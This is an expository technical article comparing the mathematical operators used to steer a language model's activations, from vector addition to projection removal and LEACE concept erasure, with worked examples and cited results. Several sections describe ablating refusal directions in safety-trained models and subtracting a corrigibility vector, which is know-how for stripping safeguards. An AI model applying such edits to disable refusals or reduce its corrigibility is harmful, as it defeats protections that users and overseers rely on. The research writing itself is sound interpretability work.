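# Choosing the mathematical operator for editing a language model's activations

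## Activations, concept directions and the choice of operator

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes between taking in a prompt and producing a reply. The prompt and the model's weights, the parameters set by training, stay the same. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) places steering beside two more familiar ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. In the usual procedure, as the paper describes it, someone picks a concept, such as honesty or refusal, computes a vector that represents the concept's direction inside the model, and adds that vector to the model's internal state as it generates text.

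Besides adding such a vector to the internal state, one can delete the part of the state that lies along the vector, hold that part at a fixed value, stop it from rising above a limit, or turn the whole state towards the vector. Each of these is an *operator*, a function that takes an internal state h and returns an edited state h'. With the same vector, different operators produce different edited states, and sometimes very different text.

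### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each layer updates it. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*, written h. We can picture an activation with d numbers as an arrow from the origin in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space.

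*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how layers update a token's vector. Each token starts with an embedding, a vector the model looks up for it. Each layer applies a linear map to the current vector, computes an output from the result, and adds that output to the vector. The running total, called the *residual stream*, equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

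This additive design largely explains why steering can work. What one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so an edit in the middle of the network can affect everything after it. Layers can also keep different information in different subspaces (smaller flat spaces inside the whole), so it may be possible to change one thing and leave the rest alone. But Elhage and colleagues estimate that, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so their outputs have to share dimensions. The stream also has no privileged axes, because rotating the entire space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single coordinate of h therefore has no special significance, so researchers look for directions instead.

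### Finding a concept direction

A popular way to find a concept direction is the *difference of means*. For refusal, for example, one runs the model on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, and records the activation at one chosen layer and token, often the last token of the prompt. Subtracting the average activation for the answered prompts from the average for the refused prompts gives a vector. Dividing that vector by its length gives the *concept direction* v, which has length 1.

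In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) survey more than 130 papers and report that early studies took the difference between a single pair of inputs, and that larger sets give better vectors. They prefer contrastive pairs, two versions of one example that differ in the concept, because any other difference between the groups can also end up in the average. This includes the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so researchers have to shuffle the order of the options when prompts offer A and B.

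Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, find a concept direction by pairing up activations, subtracting within each pair, and taking the first principal component of the differences, which is roughly the direction along which they vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. One can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from h whether the concept is present, and use its weights as the direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It supplies directions without labels, but the wanted concept may not be among them.

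### Why a direction leaves the operation open

All of these recipes find something that correlates with a concept, but the model may or may not use it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate the claim that one can read a feature off an activation from the claim that later computation relies on it. A successful probe supports only the first claim. Zou and colleagues had already warned that what works for reading a concept may not control it. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports a case in which the direction that best separated the classes was the least effective to remove of those tested.

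In a 2024 study of refusal, Andy Arditi and co-authors computed one difference of means and used it in two separate edits, adding it to activations at its full length and removing the component along it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that these edits use different mathematical objects. Addition uses a displacement, whose length sets the strength of the edit, while removal uses only a line through the origin, so the length has no effect. Both edits worked, but Yao and colleagues argue that neither experiment establishes the joint conclusion that there is a single refusal direction. Conventions for length also vary between addition methods, so the same coefficient can stand for different displacements. Keeping v at length 1 and writing the strength as a separate number s avoids that confusion.

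A direction that works with one operation may not work with another. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes adding a direction, which tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, from removing it, which gives evidence about whether it is necessary. A direction could be sufficient but not necessary if the model had another way to produce the same behaviour.

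The difference of means also suits some inputs better than others. Adding it moves the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it. But Wehner and colleagues cite work by Im and Li in which adding the same vector to activations that already showed the concept caused large drops in performance. So it matters where an activation lies before the edit, and only some operators adjust for that.

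### Splitting an activation in two

To compare operators, split the activation into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

h = pv + r, where p = v·h and v·r = 0.

The number p is the *projection*, which measures how far h extends along the concept direction. The remainder r is the rest of h. Because the two parts are perpendicular, the squared length of h is p² plus the squared length of r. In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) use this split to show that several steering methods are variations on one formula. The methods shift the part along v, set it to zero, or set it to a new value.

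Many operators leave r unchanged and replace p with f(p), which gives h' = h + (f(p) − p)v, so they differ only in f.

| Operator | New projection | Remainder r |
|---|---|---|
| Addition of strength s | p + s | unchanged |
| Projection removal | 0 | unchanged |
| Clamping to c | c | unchanged |
| Capping at t | the smaller of p and t | unchanged |
| Floor at t | the larger of p and t | unchanged |
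| Rescaling along v by k | kp | unchanged |
| Rotation | set by the target angle | changes |
| Movement along a curve | set by the position on the curve | can change |

Addition preserves the differences in projection between activations, so if one prompt's projection was 3 higher than another's, it still is afterwards. Removal and clamping erase these differences. Behaviour can change even when r does not. Transformers normalise the stream before each layer processes it, so a large change in p alters r's relative contribution.

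Zou and colleagues listed three operators in 2023, and the list is a convenient starting point. They call addition *linear combination*, h' = h ± sv, with one sign to stimulate the concept and the other to suppress it. Their *piece-wise operation* also adds a multiple of v but picks the sign to match the sign of p, so that it amplifies whatever is already there. *Projection* removes the component along v, h' = h − pv. (Their formula divides by the squared length of the vector, which is 1 here.)

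They also varied the vector. A fixed vector pushes every input the same way, which they considered a weakness, so they tried computing a contrast vector for each input by running the input under two opposed prompts and subtracting the activations. This controlled the model considerably better but required extra computation for every input. An edit can therefore adapt to the input through its vector as well as its operator.

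Later work has added more operators. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) defines clamping as removing the old component and adding a fixed one in a single step. Wehner and colleagues add matrices that scale several directions at once, rotations, and affine maps, which multiply the activation by a matrix and then add a vector.

### What the operators assume about encoding

Most of this work is based on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a model has a direction for each concept and that how far an activation extends along that direction indicates how strongly the concept is present. Several concepts can be present at once because their vectors add up. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises this by treating h as the sum of one vector per concept. For example, an input about the Matterhorn might have large projections on directions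 for tallness, symmetry and peak (adapted from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

The strong version of the hypothesis holds that models encode all features this way, and the weak version that they encode some. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples to the strong version. They find the weak version almost impossible to refute, since any feature that isn't encoded this way can be treated as one it never covered. They propose testing one feature at a time and specifying the model, layer and data. The result can also depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.

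Steering may not need the hypothesis to be exactly true. Ostermann and colleagues rely only on approximate linear structure that is stable enough for edits to have predictable effects. That seems reasonable, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift from layer to layer, magnitudes may saturate, and the directions for different concepts are rarely at exact right angles. Several competing accounts of how a model encodes a concept fit this approximate linear structure, and each suits a different operator.

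In the simplest account, p is the amount of the concept, so p = 0 means the concept is absent. Projection removal relies on this assumption when it sets p to 0 to remove the concept.

**Measuring from a reference point.** Marshall and colleagues argue that the origin is not a natural default. Typical activations often lie far from it, and the typical level of most behaviours is not zero. They define the amount of the concept as p − p₀, where p₀ is a *reference point*, such as the average projection on examples without the concept. The amount is then an affine function of h, meaning it has a constant term, rather than a strictly linear one. The choice of reference point matters a great deal for removal, which has to set p to some value, but not for addition, which shifts p by s whatever the reference point.

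A concept may need more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* generalises the two main operators, addition and removal, from one direction to k. Addition takes a separate strength for each direction, and removal deletes everything inside the subspace they span. If a concept uses several directions, removing only one leaves the others in place. A feature with several dimensions can still be linear. Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that what matters about linearity is that features add together and that scaling a feature changes its intensity, and both can be true of such a feature.

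If a concept is treated as an **angle**, the orientation of h carries the concept and its length does not. Doubling h doubles the projection p, and so doubles the amount of the concept as measured by projection, but the angle between h and v stays the same. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares two operators that use the same unit direction. Addition moves the activation along that direction, while a method called COAST sets the cosine of the angle to a target and keeps the length of h. *Selective Steering* (2026) builds on a related method that rotates the activation within a chosen two-dimensional plane.

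Some concepts may lie along a curved path, in which case moving an activation far enough in any straight line takes it off the path. Days of the week are the standard example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the days are arranged in a circle, and that moving an activation around the circle changes the output predictably.

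More than one of these accounts can be true of the same model. For example, a model might encode refusal roughly along a line and weekdays on a circle, and the best description of a single concept might change between layers.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, and small enough to follow by hand. Suppose that the average projection on v is 4 for examples without the concept and 8 for examples with it. The difference of means is then the vector 4v. Consider three activations, each with a remainder r of length 12:

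| Activation | Projection p | Length of r | Length of h | Angle to v | p − 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 12 | 13 | about 113° | −9 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 13 | about 67° | 1 |
| C | 9 | 12 | 15 | about 53° | 5 |

B contains a fair amount of the concept when measured from zero, but hardly any when measured from the "absent" average of 4, where it looks like an ordinary example without the concept. C lies just beyond the "present" average. A is far below both averages, yet it has the same length as B. An operator that gives a sensible result for one of the three may give a bad result for another.

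### What experiments measure

A steering experiment has to show that the target behaviour changed and that other things did not. For refusal, the basic measure is the share of replies in which the model declines. Marshall and colleagues had a second language model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, judge each reply, and they tested harmful and harmless prompts separately. With harmful prompts alone, an edit that makes a model refuse everything would score perfectly.

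An edit should also have what Ostermann and colleagues call specificity, meaning that it makes a targeted change with little effect on unrelated abilities. *Perplexity* is a quick check on fluency. It measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so higher is worse. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A model can stay fluent and still lose knowledge or reasoning ability, so researchers also run general tests such as MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions across many subjects. Guessing scores about 25%, so a score near that level after an edit means little of the tested knowledge is still usable.

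Operators are hard to compare because their strength settings use different units. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength of rotation-based methods by angle, from 0° to 180°, and the strength of addition by a coefficient from −10 to 10. A coefficient of 5 does not correspond to a fixed angle, because the angle it produces depends on the length and starting position of each activation. A fair test therefore compares the damage at equal levels of the target behaviour, or plots damage against target behaviour over the whole range of strengths.

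## Adding a fixed vector

Addition is the simplest operator and, according to Wehner and colleagues, the most popular. It replaces an activation h with

h' = h + sv,

where v is the concept direction and s is the strength. A positive s pushes towards the concept and a negative s pushes away from it. Every input gets the same push.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model, from the input tokens to a prediction of the next token. To steer the model, someone first chooses a layer, a set of token positions and a strength s. The model runs normally up to the chosen layer, where the code adds the fixed vector v, multiplied by s, to the activation at each chosen position. The remaining layers then process the edited activations as usual. The code appends the predicted token to the input and repeats the procedure for the next one.

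The layer where the vector is added matters because a concept takes several layers to form, and after a certain point the model has already used it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat. Activations for examples with and without a behaviour began to separate about a third of the way through the network. Layer 13 and its neighbours gave the largest effects, and a vector taken from layer 13 lost most of its effect when added at about layer 17 or later.

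Some researchers add the vector at every token the model generates, which can control the model better but also disturbs its other abilities more. Others add it only at the last token of the prompt. That single edit can influence the whole reply because later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions.

Many papers multiply the raw difference of means by a coefficient without first scaling it to the length-1 vector v. In the worked example, the difference of means is 4v, so a coefficient of 1 corresponds to s = 4.

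### The worked example with s = 4

| Activation | Projection | Length | Angle to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 → −1 | 13 → about 12.0 | 113° → 95° |
| B | 5 → 9 | 13 → 15 | 67° → 53° |
| C | 9 → 13 | 15 → about 17.7 | 53° → 43° |

B is still 10 above A, because addition shifts every projection equally. Only B ends up close to 8, the average for examples with the concept. A is still below 4, the average for examples without it. C already had plenty of the concept and is now well beyond a typical example of it. Marshall and colleagues consider this a major limitation of addition because it doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so the chosen strength doesn't fully determine how the model behaves afterwards.

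Adding v also changes an activation's length and angle together. B gets longer and turns towards v, while A turns towards v and gets slightly shorter because its projection onto v moves closer to zero. If the model's behaviour changes, we can't tell from the experiment whether the change in length or the change in angle was responsible.

### What addition assumes

Using one vector for every input assumes that the concept has the same direction in all of them. The inventors of activation addition, discussed below, took its success as evidence that this is roughly true, at least in the contexts they examined. But a vector's effect can vary a lot from prompt to prompt. A successful vector also need not be the model's only direction for the concept. Wehner and colleagues cite a study that found 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each made a model write code.

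Addition also relies on the assumption that equal shifts have equal effects, so moving from 5 to 9 should do as much as moving from 9 to 13. This assumption fails if later layers stop responding to increases in the concept above some level.

Finally, the later layers have to work properly on an activation that may be unlike any they received in training. This is plausible for small shifts, which leave most activations within their usual range, but much less plausible for large ones.

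Addition is a good choice when these assumptions hold. Adding the full difference of means is provably the smallest affine edit that makes the two groups' averages equal.

### Why large coefficients stop working

Much of the problem comes from the normalisation before each layer, which makes only each part's share of the total length matter. In activation B, the remainder r makes up 12/13 of the length, or 92%. With s = 4 it makes up 80%, and with s = 100 only 11%. The remainder contains nearly everything the model has worked out about the prompt, so a large s makes that information a small part of the layer's input. Raising s further, from 100 to 200, changes the normalised activation very little, so the effect saturates.

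*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that when the vector is added at every position and its coefficient grows without bound, the model's output in the limit depends only on the steering vector, not on the prompt.

They also analyse a simplified model without normalisation, and there the trouble comes from competition between tokens. Call the coefficient α. For each token, let M be its average log-probability after prompts with the concept minus its average log-probability after prompts without it. Steering adds αM to the token's score, apart from a constant that cancels, and the model turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A token therefore gains probability only while its M is above the current average of M, weighted by probability. That average keeps rising with α, and eventually it overtakes every token except those with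 the highest M. Here is an invented case with three tokens:

| α | "chair" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 2) | "ecstatic" (M = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 53% | 39% |
| 3 | 1% | 33% | 66% |
| 5 | under 1% | 6% | 94% |

"Happy" suits joyful text, but its probability peaks near a strength of α = 2 and then falls as "ecstatic" gains probability. At high strengths, nearly all the probability is on very few words.

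Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this rise and fall in real models too, in tests of eleven models and twelve concepts. The share of replies that a judge model classified as showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, rising and then levelling off. In the exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

Measured expression of a concept often falls as the coefficient rises, although in their theory the concept's total probability never does. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the coefficient from 1 to 20 and scored whole replies. Expression of most traits rose, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Expression probably declined because a judge can't detect much personality in incoherent text. Some traits tied to format or style did benefit from stronger steering. *Activation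 Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found the same problem in a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, which produced less coherent text under uniform steering as the coefficient rose.

So the coefficient needs an upper limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps quality loss within a fixed limit. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied such limits to contrastive activation addition, described below. With a 1% limit on capability loss, 37.5% of settings passed on both behaviour and capability. A 3% limit raised this to 72.7%, and a 5% limit added little.

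### Activation addition: one pair of prompts

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built steering vectors from just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They padded the prompts to the same number of tokens, ran the model on each, and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer, position by position. They then multiplied the result by a coefficient, typically below 15, and added it to the activations at the start of the user's prompt.

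Adding a fixed vector worked very well for steering topics. A vector made by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings", added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), made the model discuss weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also improved the model's predictions on sentences about weddings and barely changed its answers to unrelated factual questions.

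Results on tone were weaker. Turner and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to continue positive film reviews with negative text. Steering raised the success rate from 21% to 40%, compared with 27% for prompting, but also raised the text's perplexity from 17 to 29. The best competing method reached 47% with no loss of fluency. On a set of toxic forum posts, steering reduced the toxicity score only from 0.323 to 0.305 and more than doubled perplexity.

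In an early version of the work, the method seemed to be the best available for reducing toxicity and for one kind of sentiment control. The expanded version withdraws that claim because stronger methods had since been published and the advantage didn't hold across datasets. Panickssery and colleagues add that the method doesn't work consistently across behaviours or prompts.

### Inference-time intervention: selected attention heads

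*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) edits attention heads in LLaMA-7B to make the model more truthful. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens and add it to the residual stream. The paper uses data from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to trigger common misconceptions.

They trained a linear probe on the output of every head to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They kept the 48 best heads and shifted the output x of each one:

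x' = x + ασθ,

where θ is that head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is the strength, which they set to 15. Measuring in standard deviations gives a bigger push to heads whose outputs naturally vary more. The shift is constant, so it amounts to adding one fixed vector per layer. One can store that vector in the model's bias terms, the constants it adds anyway, and steering then costs nothing extra to run.

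The main score multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying that it has no comment. Using 5% of the questions, Li and colleagues got these results:

| Method | True × informative |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% |
| Inference-time intervention | 43.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% |
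| Examples in the prompt plus intervention | 51.4% |

Intervention scored higher than fine-tuning but lower than putting worked examples in the prompt. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, intervention doubled the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Increasing the intervention strength α first raised the score, then lowered it as "no comment" replies became more common.

Using the difference of means as the vector scored 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's weights, even though the probe was trained to separate true from false. Editing every head scored 35.4% at its best strength, so restricting the edit to some heads helped.

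Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) later tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They measured the probability the model assigned to prewritten truthful and false replies to open-ended questions. The intervention made truthful replies more likely and false ones less likely, by about the same amount, so the original finding held up under a different test.

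### Contrastive activation addition: many pairs of answers

Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024) returned to the residual stream and used hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of one. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but the first ends with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and the second with the letter of the alternative. They averaged the differences in activation at the letter across all pairs, then added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt.

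"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of choosing the corrigible answer, the one that accepts change or correction, was 0.57 without steering. Adding the corrigibility vector raised it to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. Steering also worked on top of a system prompt (standing instructions) that asked for the behaviour, raising corrigibility from 0.79 to 0.93. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was an exception, because adding its vector lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

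A vector that works on multiple-choice questions may not work in free text. Pres and colleagues found that the corrigibility vector got the model to accept a change to its programming when it could choose between options A and B, but not without them. In their likelihood test, the vectors had smaller effects than earlier reports had suggested. The myopia vector, for a preference for immediate rewards, made both short-sighted and far-sighted replies less likely. The test is limited because GPT-4 wrote the replies, which Llama might never have produced.

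Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether such vectors push a model towards a meaning or only towards an answer letter. They built vectors from questions about social norms where A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. The push towards the original letters stayed strong, at 3.00 to 4.13 compared with 4.63 before the change, while the push towards the original meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. A component with only 15.4% of the vector's squared length accounted for 96.3% of the letter effect. On the same data, a version of inference-time intervention also pushed towards letters rather than meanings in all three models tested.

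The examples used to build these vectors always paired the same letter with the same meaning, so the vectors had little chance of separating the two. Vectors for a different set of moral judgements followed meaning instead. The risk of confusing letter with meaning is a good reason to shuffle the options when building a vector and to test it on free text.

Gao and colleagues ran that second test, using the published vectors on two Llama 2 models. Judges' scores rose by 1.60 for hallucination (making things up) and by 1.11 for sycophancy, but refusal showed no clear change. So the sycophancy vector works in free text despite failing on multiple-choice questions, and the refusal vector does the reverse. The original paper had already reported almost no change in free-text refusal for the 7B model, with scores of 4.60 when the vector was subtracted, 4.62 when it was left out and 4.62 when it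 was added.

### Did addition beat fine-tuning for sycophancy?

When the contrastive results first came out, the team reported that addition outperformed fine-tuning on sycophancy and that combining the two methods could help more. One critic replied that fine-tuning had nearly eliminated sycophancy and that steering had not reduced it further. The team answered that each method on its own had brought sycophancy close to zero in that test, so there was no room for a further reduction.

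The paper's final figures come from a new round of scoring. GPT-4 rated free-text replies from the 7B model, after fine-tuning on the same multiple-choice questions that produced the vector:

| Fine-tuning | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Towards sycophancy | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Against sycophancy | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.58 |

Fine-tuning against sycophancy had no effect on sycophancy in free text, and fine-tuning towards it eliminated it instead of increasing it. Subtracting the vector reduced sycophancy, and worked better alone than combined with fine-tuning.

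This is weak evidence that addition is the better method. Panickssery and colleagues describe the ratings as running from 1 to 10, yet most of these averages are below 1, so the model was hardly sycophantic to begin with. They also say that they didn't optimise the fine-tuning, and that doing so could shrink the advantage of adding a vector. The data support the narrower conclusion that a vector built from multiple-choice answers can carry over to free text when one simple kind of fine-tuning on the same answers does not.

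Surveys of the literature can't settle the question either. Wehner and colleagues count 18 comparisons in which editing a model's internal representations controlled behaviour better than fine-tuning, and 5 in which it did worse, but they warn that most of these comparisons come from papers that propose editing methods.

### Renormalising after addition

Some researchers follow the addition with a second step that restores the activation's original length, in order to protect the quality of the text:

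h'' = (|h| / |h + sv|)(h + sv).

In the worked example, B has length 15 after the addition, so restoring its original length of 13 means multiplying it by 13/15. This reduces its projection from 9 to 7.8 and the length of its remainder from 12 to 10.4. The final projections of A, B and C are about −1.1, 7.8 and 11.0. The gaps between the projections have changed, and so has r. Addition followed by rescaling is therefore a rotation towards v, by an angle that depends on the starting point.

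Renormalising the activation after adding v has little effect on the next layer, which normalises its input anyway. It helps the layers after that, because they add their outputs to the residual stream, and those outputs would count for less if the stream had an unusually large norm. Renormalising doesn't make large strengths safe, because as the strength s grows, the activation still ends up pointing along v whatever the prompt was.

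*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) adds the vector just before one of the model's normalisation steps.

### Adding several vectors at once

To steer two concepts together, one can add both vectors:

h' = h + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂.

Adding two unit vectors v₁ and v₂ with strengths s₁ and s₂ raises the projection on v₁ by s₁ + s₂(v₁·v₂). If the directions are perpendicular, the second term is zero and each concept gets its intended shift. Otherwise, each addition also changes the projection on the other direction. If both strengths are 4 and v₁·v₂ = 0.5, each projection rises by 6 instead of the intended 4. If v₁·v₂ = −0.5, each rises by only 2. One can correct for this by solving for the strengths that produce the intended shifts, which are about 2.7 each in the first case.

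That fixes the projections but not necessarily the behaviour, since later layers may still combine the concepts. Wehner and colleagues cite a case in which steering towards happiness alone made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The total edit also grows with the number of vectors. Nine perpendicular vectors of strength 4 add up to a vector of length 12, which equals the length of the whole remainder in the worked example.

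In the studies that Wehner and colleagues review, steering several concepts at once generally weakens control over each and does more damage to the model's other abilities. To reduce these problems, researchers have tried adding each vector at a different layer, making the vectors perpendicular first, adding each one only at some tokens, and adjusting the strengths during generation. Using separate layers limits how many concepts one can steer. Making vectors perpendicular changes at least one of them, and if two concepts overlap in the model, this may remove part of a vector that was needed to steer its concept.

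## Removing a component by projection

Where addition shifts every projection by the same amount, removal sets them all to zero and leaves only the remainder r:

h' = h − (v·h)v = r.

The projection of the result r onto v is v·h − (v·h)(v·v), which is zero because v has length 1. Of all the activations with zero projection onto v, r is the closest to h. The edit has no strength parameter to set, and repeating it changes nothing.

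In the worked example, removal has these effects:

| Activation | Projection | Length | Angle to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 → 0 | 13 → 12 | 113° → 90° |
| B | 5 → 0 | 13 → 12 | 67° → 90° |
| C | 9 → 0 | 15 → 12 | 53° → 90° |

The average projection for examples without the concept is 4, so removal leaves all three activations 4 below it. B moved down by 5, when moving down by 1 would have made it look like an ordinary example without the concept. A had the least of the concept, yet removal moved it 5 towards the concept. Zero is the wrong reference point here, and in some cases it even lies above the usual projections. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), the average projection was negative, so removal raised it by 2.1 standard deviations in one model and 1.3 in another.

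### Removing several directions

For a concept that occupies k perpendicular directions, one subtracts the component along each:

h' = h − (v₁·h)v₁ − … − (vₖ·h)vₖ.

If the directions overlap, this formula subtracts the shared part more than once. Suppose that v₁·v₂ = 0.5 and h = 4v₁, so that the projections are 4 and 2. Subtracting both components gives 4v₁ − 4v₁ − 2v₂ = −2v₂, which has projections of −1 and −2 instead of zero. The general formula corrects for the overlap. With the directions as the rows of a matrix V, it is

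h' = h − Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹Vh.

The matrix VVᵀ contains the dot products between the directions, and its inverse corrects for the double counting. One can also find perpendicular directions that span the same subspace and use the simpler formula.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* used this operator to measure how many directions refusal occupies in two models, testing subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions. For refusals that come from safety training, a single direction accounted for nearly all of the effect. Even five dimensions did not capture refusal in general, for which the subspaces came from refusing and accepting replies to the same harmless questions. Removing these subspaces had little effect on this kind of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whatever their size. It had an effect in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but replies became less coherent once the subspace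 had three dimensions. Removing a larger subspace may remove more of the concept, along with more of the other information the model encodes there.

### Removing, averaging and erasing

Instead of setting the projection to zero, one can replace it with its average p̄:

h' = h − (p − p̄)v.

In the worked example, p̄ is 6 if the average covers equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, and 4 if it covers only examples without it. Both versions discard the differences between projections, as plain removal does, but they leave activations in a range that the later layers received during training.

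*Concept erasure* aims instead to stop a classifier from predicting the concept from the edited activation. Fixing the projection at 0 or at 6 is equivalent for a linear classifier, because its constant term can absorb the shift. Erasure therefore depends on whether the classifier can still predict the concept from the remainder r. It often can when v comes from a probe's weights, since other directions may also be correlated with the concept.

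### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed these other directions by repeating the process. They trained a linear classifier to predict the concept and removed the component along its weights, so that classifier could no longer predict the concept. They then trained a new classifier on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no classifier did better than guessing the most common label. The method is called *iterative nullspace projection* because each round projects the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, which contains everything its weights send to zero. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, and for a yes/no concept each round removes one dimension.

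The main test in "Null It Out" removed gender from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for words. A linear classifier separated the most male-associated words from the most female-associated ones with 100% accuracy before the removal and 49.3% after 35 rounds of projection. Learning the directions from data worked much better than picking them by hand. Ten rounds reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7%.

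However, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. The method protects only against linear classifiers, as Ravfogel and colleagues make clear, and the later layers of a language model are not linear. Researchers have since built nonlinear erasers, and *MANCE* (2026) adds a step that keeps the erasers' edits close to naturally occurring activations.

The task also needs far fewer than thirty-five rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced them with a single projection along the difference of means. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the space less, although the iterative method scored better on a test of word associations.

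### The theorem behind LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Removing the component along the difference between two classes' averages makes those averages equal, so one projection is enough. A classifier's weights usually point in a somewhat different direction, so removing the component along them leaves part of the difference for the next round.

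The proof relies on the fact that a linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output at the class's average activation. Under a convex loss, such as those commonly used in training, spreading outputs around their average can't reduce the expected loss. So the classifier does no better on the real examples than it would if every example were at its class average. If the class averages are equal, every example would then be at the same point, so the classifier can't beat a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a classifier can beat a constant guess by giving a small weight to the direction of the difference.

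"Better" here refers to the loss, not to the share of correct answers. Here is an invented case with ten examples of each class:

| | Nine examples at | One example at | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| Concept present | 1 | −9 | 0 |

The averages are equal, so ordinary training settles on a constant guess. But a threshold set by hand at 0 would classify 90% of the examples correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score can still tend to rank examples with the concept above those without it when the averages are equal.

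The guarantee also covers the dataset as a whole, not every subset of it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a classifier may still recover gender among nurses alone after gender has become unpredictable across all professions taken together.

### Why the smallest edit is oblique

An affine edit equalises the averages exactly when its matrix sends the difference of means to zero. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which destroys the activation. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine edit that equalises the averages while changing activations least, measured by the average squared distance between h and h'.

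Its general formula has three steps. First subtract the average activation μ and *whiten* the result, which means rescaling the space so that the data vary equally in all directions and no two directions are correlated. Then find the part that is correlated with the concept. Finally, convert that part back to the original scale and subtract it from h. For a yes/no concept, with v along the difference of means and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, this simplifies to

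h' = h − (w·(h − μ))v, where w = Σ⁻¹v / (v·Σ⁻¹v).

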